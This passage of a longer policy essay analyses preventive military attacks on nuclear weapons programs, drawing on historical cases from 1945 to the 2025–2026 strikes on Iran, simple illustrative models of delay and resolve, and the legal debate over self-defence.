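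Fuhrmann and Kreps's own statistics seem to be evidence against this. In a 2009 draft of their first study, they concluded that neither likely retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking, and that governments will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. Fuhrmann notes that many of the factors he discusses were statistically insignificant in their analysis. If governments really ignored these factors, the selection problem would be much smaller.

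These comparisons may not show that costs are unimportant. With so few attacks, a real influence can fail to reach statistical significance. The data also include plans that governments seriously considered and then dropped. If a president abandons a plan because it would start a war, that is evidence that costs matter, but grouping the plan with actual attacks can make it look like evidence that they don't. A threat may lead governments to consider an attack, while costs and feasibility decide whether they carry it out.

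Selection can also make force look less effective than it is. Governments attack the rivals they fear most, and those may also be the most determined to recover. Iraq responded to an attack with a secret program, but a less hostile country might have given up. In wartime, attackers also hit nuclear sites because they are already bombing other targets, sometimes with little thought about whether it will work. The record could therefore understate what a careful attacker could do to a moderately determined government. It is still a poor guide to attacks on strong countries, because Iraq is the only state in it that attacked a rival able to answer with nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear facility in 1991 and missed by a wide margin.

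Targets have also learned from earlier attacks. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps expected bombing Iran to work poorly, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have undisclosed plants, and had enough skilled people to rebuild quickly. They were partly wrong, since the attackers wrecked all three working enrichment plants and Iran has not hurried to restore them. But the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), written during the second war, predicted that Iran would keep its nuclear expertise and probably the key materials for a bomb.

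The attacks with the best results came early in a weapons program, when force is hardest to justify to other governments. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that caused delay came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, probably because a young program may depend on a single building. But in Bas and Coe's model, the attacker waits until a bomb seems close, and by then the program may have several sites and thousands of trained people. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer cautions that bombing an early research reactor may have very different results from attacking a country that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel.

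### Weighing delay against resolve

Kreps and Fuhrmann measured a country's ability to build a bomb, while Reiter also stressed that an attack can increase its determination to do so. A simple model shows how to weigh one against the other. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates for any country. Let *q* be the chance that the government commits itself to building a bomb, and *F*(*t*) the chance that a committed program finishes within *t* years. If an attack delays the program by *d* years, the chance of a bomb within *N* years is

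*q* × *F*(*N* − *d*).

Here *d* is the final delay, after allowing for any faster work in response to the attack.

Suppose that without an attack *q* is 0.3 and *F*(10) is 0.8. The chance of a bomb within ten years is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. An attack that delays the program by three years leaves it seven years of work in that period, and *F*(7) is 0.5. If the government is no more committed than before, the risk falls to 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. But if the attack convinces its leaders that they need a bomb and *q* rises to 0.8, the risk becomes 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is higher than it would have been without the attack, despite the delay.

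The attack lowers the ten-year risk only if *q* × 0.5 is less than 0.24, so *q* must stay below 0.48. A three-year delay can therefore make up for, at most, a rise in *q* from 0.3 to just under 0.48. The result also depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. The next table keeps the three-year delay and the starting *q* of 0.3, and adds invented values of *F* for other periods.

| Years ahead | *F* without attack | *F* with attack | Risk without attack | Attack lowers the risk if *q* stays below |
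|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 9% | any value |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 28.5% | about 0.31 |

Over five years, the attack reduces the risk even if the government becomes fully committed to building a bomb, because there is not enough time to finish one. Over 20 years, almost any increase in commitment outweighs the delay. People can therefore disagree about whether the same attack is worthwhile because they are considering different time periods. A delay can be worth more than the model suggests if something else stops the program in the meantime, as the Gulf War did in Iraq.

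The starting value of *q* matters just as much. If a government is already 70% likely to build a bomb, the ten-year risk without an attack is 56%. An attack with the same three-year delay lowers that risk to at most 50%, even if the government becomes completely determined to build one. An attack can't strengthen a government's resolve much if it has already decided to build a bomb. This may be another reason the Syrian case turned out well, since a government that secretly builds a reactor with North Korean help is probably close to that decision. Iraq and Iran had apparently not decided when they were attacked in 1981 and 2025, so their resolve could increase more.

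Early attacks therefore have a disadvantage that does not appear in a study of delay alone. A young program is easier to cripple, and Kreps and Fuhrmann find that attacks cause the most delay at that stage. But the government is also more likely to be undecided then, so provoking it may do the most harm.

Advocates of force could answer that an attack may also lower *q*, by convincing a government that its enemies will bomb whatever it builds. That is possible, and fear may be restraining Iran now. But in Bas and Coe's model, policies that slow nuclear programs or improve monitoring can encourage states to start them. If that is right, an outsider who changes either *q* or *d* may unintentionally change the other.

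Governments can also try to lower *q* directly. Reiter suggests that the United States could promise not to invade countries such as North Korea in return for substantial concessions on their weapons. In the example, a promise that reduced *q* from 0.3 to about 0.19 would cut the ten-year risk to 15%, the same level as a three-year delay that provoked nobody. But the other government would have to believe the promise, which is harder after an attack.

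## Why have great powers not attacked each other's nuclear programs?

A list of past attacks on weapons programs leaves out the rivals that governments considered too strong or too dangerous to strike. American officials discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1940s and an attack on China's nuclear program in the 1960s. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it too might attack China, but neither country went ahead. These cases resemble a contest between the United States and China over AI more closely than the raids on Iraq or Syria do, because the target could have hit back hard. The surviving documents show that officials rarely held back for a single reason, and that several badly wanted to attack.

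### Preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–1950

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that preventive war had well-placed supporters, though they often spoke of it cryptically because Americans saw themselves as people who never struck first. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that offensive measures would be "the only generally effective means of defense". When the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, forwarded the report to President Harry Truman, they bracketed the passages on preventive war and told him that such a change of policy was a political decision for him.

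General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force meant to destroy the United States. By that definition, almost any preventive attack would count as self-defence. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

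Marc Trachtenberg argues in *The Cold War and After* that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than most scholars realised, and admits that he once thought otherwise. In a roundtable on the book (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), the political scientist Richard Betts praises that admission, but thinks Trachtenberg is too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war and pays too little attention to how it differs from pre-emption.

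The military case for attacking was weak. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks would probably not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it.

In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, considered and rejected deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union. It predicted that the Soviet Union would survive the bombing and still be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia, so America's allies in Western Europe would suffer for an American attack. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many people, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable order afterwards. But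 it allowed for striking first if a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin.

The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb when NSC 68 was written in 1950. The test came sooner than American intelligence had expected, so a president who planned to attack at the last safe moment would probably have waited too long. NSC 68 recommended a rapid military build-up instead of an attack, to put off the danger it predicted by about 1954.

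Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into these years, when military planners thought mainly about winning a war. Still, Truman never adopted the policy the Bikini board had suggested.

### American plans against China's bomb, 1960–1964

President John F. Kennedy came closer to ordering an attack. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration went well beyond discussing one. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

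The Joint Chiefs were more doubtful. In April, General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, because China might sign and then violate it. If the United States acted alone, it also risked retaliation and would struggle to justify itself abroad. LeMay thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or gave way.

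In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained". Plotting against another communist state was also politically dangerous for him, because his government was in a bitter public quarrel with China over doctrine and a leak would have damaged the Soviet Union's standing among communists everywhere.

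The administration kept looking for ways to act without the Soviets, including a commando raid from Taiwan. Kennedy doubted the aircraft would get through, and did not want another plan based on hope, like the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. In December 1963, a few weeks after his assassination, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

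Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most careful work on whether the United States should attack China's nuclear program. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not retaliate in kind. He expected China to use its weapons mainly to deter an attack on its own territory. In April 1964 he weighed the case for destroying the program. He thought this would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American intelligence might not have found all the important sites, and even a successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, with China probably rebuilding underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

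Johnson thought other governments might accept force against a country that was flouting a worldwide arms control treaty. But China would probably have tested a bomb before anyone could negotiate such a treaty.

George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, disagreed with Johnson's calm view of the threat. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought Johnson had underestimated how much an attack would discourage other countries from building bombs.

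Johnson was right to worry about intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. The bomb actually used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson believed was "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". That plant had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964, three months before he finished his study. If commandos had destroyed only the Baotou plant, the planners might have thought they had succeeded, but China could still have tested its bomb.

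On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his senior advisers to let China test its bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the option of attacking China's nuclear program if war with China broke out for another reason. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador took China's bomb for granted. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was campaigning as the candidate of peace, though Burr and Richelson cannot say how much that mattered. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

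### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, killing about 50 soldiers, and fighting continued along the border through the summer. That August a Soviet diplomat who worked for the KGB asked a State Department official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of the conversation. The State Department called the question a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed, saying the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

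Our explanations for Soviet restraint come from American analysts, who were guessing at what Soviet leaders thought. The analysts doubted that bombing could permanently remove the Chinese threat and believed that Moscow wanted to avoid a full-scale war. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer an attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, was less worried than some other Americans. He wrote that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be no disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons.

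Burr's documents do not show whether the Soviet Union actually planned to attack China or was trying to frighten it. A study by CNA, an American research organisation, describes the threats as coercive diplomacy, because Moscow also repeatedly offered to negotiate over the border. That reading fits what followed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the Soviet approaches to foreign governments convinced China's leaders that the danger was real, and talks opened in October. A full settlement took more than a decade.

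Using the threat to get a meeting was still dangerous. China's leaders left Beijing and put the country's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The crisis also made the United States a more attractive partner for China, although the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* dates the first signs of a change in Chinese policy to autumn 1968, before the border fighting.

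### North Korea in 1994

War with North Korea could have been nearly as destructive as war with a great power. In spring 1994, North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had the military prepare a plan to strike the site and was confident that the strike itself would succeed.

He was much less confident about what would come next. Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. According to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told President Bill Clinton in May that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. South Korea's president opposed a strike. American intelligence also thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and nobody knew how to find that plutonium.

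Clinton chose to seek sanctions and prepared to send reinforcements. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the plutonium program, which became a formal agreement in October. The freeze lasted about eight years, longer than the four or five years that Robert Johnson had expected to gain by bombing China. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

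### What followed, and what survival can prove

None of these rivals used its bomb in war, but the Soviet Union sometimes took serious risks after it had one. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet test, and having the bomb may have made him bolder. In 1962 the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the crisis that followed could easily have ended in nuclear war.

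China behaved more like the country Robert Johnson had described than the one Kennedy feared. On the day of its test it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the bomb did not lead to a wave of attacks on its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's program would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but the fear that other countries would follow China had some basis. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and China is widely thought to have later given Pakistan a bomb design.

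The fact that no nuclear war followed is weak evidence that restraint was safe, because we would probably have avoided one even if the yearly risk had been 1%. At that rate, the chance of getting through 40 years of the Cold War without one would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, compared with about 96% at a yearly risk of 0.1%. Johnson's forecast of Chinese caution is better evidence, because he made it before the test and China's later conduct matched it.

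This uncertainty does not justify having attacked. A preventive war in 1950 would almost certainly have killed a great many people and carried other risks, and we don't know how it would have ended.

### Why a declining state might attack

War is wasteful, so two governments that know roughly who would win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future power. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it has a good chance of winning. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have since applied this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

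A simple version has two states that dispute something worth 1 in every period, such as control of a territory for a year. Four quantities describe the position of the declining state:

- *p* is its chance of winning a war now.
- Δ is how far that chance will fall by the next period.
- *c* is what the war would cost it.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one.

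Owning the territory for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state attacks and the winner keeps everything, it can expect *p*/(1 − δ) − *c*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer in this period is the whole territory, worth 1. From the next period on, the rival is stronger and needs to offer only what the declining state could gain by fighting then, which may be nothing. Attack therefore pays if

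*p*/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ × max(0, (*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) − *c*).

If *p* = 0.6, Δ = 0.3, δ = 0.9 and war costs 1, attacking is worth 6 − 1 = 5, while waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.8. The declining state attacks even though its rival has offered it everything for now. If war costs 5.5 instead, attacking is worth only 0.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the state waits. With these values of *p*, Δ and δ, it attacks only if war costs less than 5, which is half the value of owning the territory for ever. If Δ were zero, it would not attack whatever the cost of war, because the rival's offer would be good enough.

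Much of the argument in Washington in 1963 and 1964 was in effect about how far China's bomb would shift the balance of power (Δ) and how much harm would follow from an attack (*c*). Kennedy expected the bomb to change the balance drastically, while Robert Johnson expected it to change very little. Fear of general war raised *c* in every case of restraint. In Europe in 1950 and Korea in 1994, allies would have suffered much of the harm.

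The formula also assumes that war stops the shift in power for good, but bombing a nuclear program may only delay it. Suppose an attack has some chance of ending the shift. If it fails, the attacker gets an average of 0.6 from the territory in this period, bears the war's losses, and then faces the same stronger rival as if it had waited. The next table shows how high the chance of success has to be for attacking to be better than waiting.

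| Cost of war | Value of attacking if war ends the shift | Value of waiting | Chance of ending the shift needed for attack to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | more than 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | more than 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | more than 81% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | attack never pays |

A government can gamble on an attack that will probably fail if the consequences for it would be minor, but if they would be serious, it needs to be fairly sure the attack will work. American planners who considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1964 faced serious consequences and had little confidence in the result. Israel faced much milder consequences when it attacked Iraq's reactor in 1981, which helps explain why it acted despite its own officials' doubts.

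In Fearon's model, neither state chooses the shift in power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state usually does choose it, for example by building a bomb. If its rival could see that choice clearly and could attack without losing too much, the threat of attack would deter the state from building. When the rival cannot see clearly, a state may build in the hope of escaping notice, or may be attacked when it is building nothing, as happened to Iraq in 2003. Better information can therefore prevent some wars, but it does not help a state that sees the shift coming and would lose too much by fighting to stop it.

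### The agreement between India and Pakistan

Rivals can agree not to attack particular sites even when neither can promise to stay weak. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. On 31 December 1988 the two prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It came into force in 1991. Every January since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites it covers, even in 2002, when both armies had mobilised along the border after an attack on India's parliament.

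The agreement relies unusually heavily on trust, because no inspectors check the lists. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Neither has attacked the other's nuclear sites, but fear of retaliation and radioactive fallout might have been enough to prevent that even without the agreement. The yearly exchange at least reminds both governments which targets could turn a limited war into a much worse one.

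The agreement also does not stop either side from becoming more powerful, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It was easier to sign because each government had facilities that the other could destroy in return. A state that had a vulnerable program and could not retaliate would have much less to offer in exchange for such a promise.

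## On what grounds were the attacks justified, and who accepted them?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other's territory or independence, a much broader ban than India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites. A government that bombs a rival's weapons program therefore has to claim an exception, argue that the rule is out of date, or say nothing. Most other governments have rejected the justifications offered, but the attackers have rarely faced serious consequences.

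### What the law allows

The UN Charter makes two exceptions to its ban on force. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, including one that is still years away. This takes nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". States must report such action to the Council, so their legal arguments are recorded in public letters.

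Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike just before it is attacked. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers take those words literally. Others point out that the article calls self-defence an "inherent" right, and infer that the Charter left older customary law in place. That law comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

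Attacks on weapons programs almost never pass Webster's test, which requires a threat that leaves "no moment for deliberation." Begin's cabinet had eight months to deliberate about Osirak. Defenders of such attacks want a looser definition of imminence, which would allow force at the last chance to stop a rival from getting a bomb, as well as at the last chance to stop an attack. This definition sets no obvious limit on how early a state could attack, because a program is usually easiest to destroy near its beginning.

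### Iraq in 1981, 1991 and 2003

Israel's ambassador told the Security Council in June 1981 that bombing Osirak was self-defence. Britain's ambassador answered in Webster's terms that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity". The Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter" and a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. It declared that Iraq was entitled to redress and urged Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. In the preamble, the members noted that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970, while Israel had never joined, and that the IAEA had testified that safeguards were working in Iraq.

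All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for the resolution condemning Israel's raid. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had helped to keep sanctions out of the text. She said her government considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This objection was much narrower than Britain's, since it left open the possibility that a preventive strike could be lawful after talks had failed.

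Ten years later the Council did authorise a war against Iraq, to reverse its invasion of Kuwait. That war included the 1991 bombing of Iraq's nuclear sites, and the Council then made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. So the most effective action against any of these programs also had the clearest legal basis, although no government had asked the Council to approve a war to prevent an Iraqi bomb.

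In September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration published a national security strategy that argued for the looser idea of imminence. The administration called its doctrine pre-emption, though most of what it described was prevention. It did not base its legal case for invading Iraq the following March on that doctrine. As Just Security, an online forum on law and security based at New York University, points out, the American government instead claimed that Iraq had broken the terms of the Security Council's ceasefire resolution, and that this breach revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force.

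In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously found Iraq in breach, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences", but did not say who would decide when that opportunity was over. The United States, Britain and Spain sought another resolution to settle this, but France threatened a veto and they could not get the nine votes they needed anyway. Peter Goldsmith, the British attorney general, had advised that a new resolution would be the safest legal course. He also wrote that international law recognised no right to use force against a danger that was not imminent. Britain, America's closest ally in the war, therefore rejected the American doctrine and relied only on the argument that earlier resolutions authorised force, which did not give every other state the same right.

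### Silence over Syria

Israel offered no legal justification for bombing Syria's reactor in 2007 because it did not admit to the attack. Syria complained to the UN about Israeli aircraft in its airspace but denied that there had been a reactor, and the Security Council did nothing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was one of the few officials to object. He said that governments with evidence of a secret reactor should have given that evidence to his inspectors before the building was destroyed.

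In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building Israel had destroyed was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and again the Council took no action. Some governments were probably glad that the reactor was gone, and others may have wanted to spare Syria embarrassment, so their silence is poor evidence that they accepted preventive force. Because Israel claimed no right to attack, it at least gave other states no legal argument to copy.

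### The arguments over Iran

The US Mission to the United Nations (2025), in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, told the Security Council that the American strikes on Iran were collective self-defence, meant to neutralise the threat that Iran's nuclear program posed to Israel and to international peace. A state can claim collective self-defence only if the ally it helps has a right to defend itself, so the American claim depended on Israel's, and Israel had attacked first. Neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. American and Iranian negotiators were also about to meet for a sixth round of talks, so it is hard to see how the United States had exhausted peaceful means if Israel had not done so in 1981.

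The United States (2026) gave broader reasons for the war that began in February 2026. It said it was protecting its allies, its forces in the region, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and it called the operation "the latest stage" of an ongoing armed conflict. Israel also invoked Article 51 in its own letter, as Meletis (2026) reports in *The attack on Iran at the UN*.

The claim of a continuing conflict matters because a state already at war does not need to show that an attack is imminent. A legal analysis on Just Security rejects the claim, noting that the American defence secretary had announced in June 2025 that a ceasefire had ended the 12-day war. The government also sent Congress and the Council new notifications, as it would for a new use of force. If other states accepted the American argument, any two countries with an old unresolved conflict could attack each other whenever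 they chose.

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, also made the more familiar argument that the attack was pre-emptive self-defence. Just Security's *Israel and the United States at War (2025-2026 Operations)* dismisses this as not credible. According to the war powers database of the Reiss Center on Law and Security, the White House told Congress that the threat from Iran had become "untenable", which means the government would no longer tolerate it, whether or not an attack was near. DAWN (2026), an American advocacy group for human rights in the Middle East, told the UN General Assembly that a military build-up lasting weeks, alongside three rounds of talks, could not satisfy the *Caroline* standard. Although DAWN is not a neutral source, its reading is hard to fault on this point, because the attackers had plenty of time to deliberate.

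European leaders mostly avoided the legal question or separated it from the outcome they wanted. Emmanuel Macron said in June 2025 that France shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb but that there was "no legality" in the American strikes. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. In 2026 Britain helped the United States and described its help as collective self-defence. In a letter reproduced in Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK's self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026), Iran's UN ambassador replied that Britain had no right to act on a request for collective self-defence and that its measures would amount to aggression.

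The IAEA was also more cautious than in 1981, when its board adopted a resolution on the Israeli raid within five days. Rafael Grossi told the Security Council on 20 June 2025 that "armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place". Iran's president complained that the agency had not condemned the United States and Israel. Grossi had stated only a general rule. He needed both sides' cooperation, and the United States was one of his agency's most powerful members.

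By the autumn of 2026 the Security Council was debating Iran's conduct instead of the attackers'. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) lists Russia, China and Niger as the votes against. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis.

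The United States, Britain, France, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia called the Council meeting that followed on 27 October, which Russia and China tried and failed to prevent. Grossi told the members that giving inspectors access was "Iran's legal obligation". The Free Press Journal reported that Iran's deputy ambassador criticised the Council for its silence about the American and Israeli "wars of aggression". Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, while China criticised American policy, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026). The referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto new sanctions (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

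The contrast with 1981 does not prove that governments have come to accept preventive force. This time one of the attackers held a veto and would have used it against any condemnation. In 1981 the United States could have vetoed the condemnation of Israel but chose not to.

### What acceptance changed in practice

Attackers have faced few penalties beyond condemnation. After the Osirak raid, the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel for part of the summer. Israel never paid Iraq the redress the UN Security Council had mentioned, and it still keeps its main nuclear site outside international safeguards. Nobody imposed sanctions on the United States or Britain for invading Iraq in 2003.

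Other governments can hurt an attacker by refusing to help it. In 1991 other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the Gulf War cost the United States. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and American taxpayers paid most of the cost of the war and the long occupation. Legal authority explains only part of the difference, because Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had urgent reasons of their own to pay in 1991. Still, the lack of a new UN Security Council resolution gave reluctant governments an easy reason to stay out in 2003.

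The response to the strikes on Iran is some evidence against the idea that an illegitimate attack drives away partners. In September 2025, three months after Macron had denied that the strikes were legal, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 nuclear agreement to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China could not veto this because the agreement's drafters had planned for a veto. If one party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

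Russia and China have refused to recognise the UN sanctions on Iran. In September 2026 they vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 members, to renew the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). In July, Western members had needed a formal vote just to put Iran on the agenda, which they won 11 to 2 (UN Security Council meeting record). The sanctions are much weaker without China's enforcement, because China is the main buyer of Iranian oil.

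Votes at the IAEA suggest that this split began before the bombing, though the attacks may have hardened the Russian and Chinese position. In February 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour, and the Council later imposed a series of sanctions. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the board found Iran in breach by only 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China opposed. By then the United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement and Russia was at war in Ukraine. After the attacks, the number of votes against Iran rose from 19 to 23, though the board's membership changes every year.

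Inspections have suffered more directly, as the Security Council warned in Resolution 487, because Iran cites the attacks as its reason for keeping inspectors out of the bombed plants. A firm condemnation in 2025 might have made that excuse less persuasive. Iraq did stay under inspection after the Council condemned the attack on it in 1981, but mainly to hide its new program.

The effect on other states' behaviour is the hardest to trace. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin invoked Article 51 and described the war as a response to a growing threat. In the same speech he said the United States had invaded Iraq "without any legal grounds". Putin would very likely have invaded Ukraine without the Iraq precedent, but it helped him present American objections as hypocrisy to governments that Washington wanted to join its sanctions.

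### When is it right to act early?

Legitimacy matters even when an attacker would suffer little without it, because a preventive attack kills people for something their government has not done and might never do, on the word of an enemy that may be mistaken. Israel suffered almost no consequences for its raid on Syria, but that is not enough to make the raid a model for other states.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Webster's test too strict, but he also rejected wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger. His main example of a justified first strike was Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border.

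Osirak fits Walzer's conditions badly. Saddam was openly hostile, but his preparation consisted of a reactor under outside supervision. Begin's best argument was that if Israel waited too long, a strike would spread radioactive material. By 2025 Iran had gone further and had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, yet Grossi said that October that Iran "is not and was not" developing nuclear weapons (Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons* (2025)). Someone who regards enrichment to 60% as active preparation for an attack could conclude that attacking Iran met Walzer's conditions.

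The High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, appointed by the UN secretary-general after the Iraq war, accepted in *A More Secure World* (2004) that a state may act alone against an imminent attack. For more distant dangers, it wanted states to take their evidence to the Security Council, because governments will judge such evidence in their own favour. The Council could then authorise preventive force, try other measures first or refuse. The panel wrote that "allowing one to so act is to allow all", and feared what would happen if every government claimed the freedom to use preventive force alone.

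Requiring a second opinion can also reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten of 100 suspected weapons programs are really heading for a bomb, and that a government's intelligence services flag about 90% of the dangerous programs and about 20% of the harmless ones. They will flag 27 programs, of which only nine are dangerous. If a second, equally good judge checks those 27 and has to agree before anyone attacks, about 12 will remain, of which eight are dangerous. The number of harmless countries attacked drops from 18 to about four, but roughly one more dangerous program is missed.

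The benefit depends on the second judge having independent evidence. In 2002 several governments agreed that Iraq was hiding weapons partly because they shared the same bad sources, whereas the returning inspectors could look for themselves. Someone who thinks a single missed program could be catastrophic might still reject the extra check.

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed holding governments accountable for their judgment before and after a preventive attack. A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council. Afterwards, an impartial commission would examine what the attackers found. The attackers would have to compensate the victims if they had been wrong, while the states that voted against them would share the costs if they had been right. Buchanan and Keohane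 also wanted to remove the veto from these decisions, and suggested that a coalition of democracies could decide if the Council failed to act.

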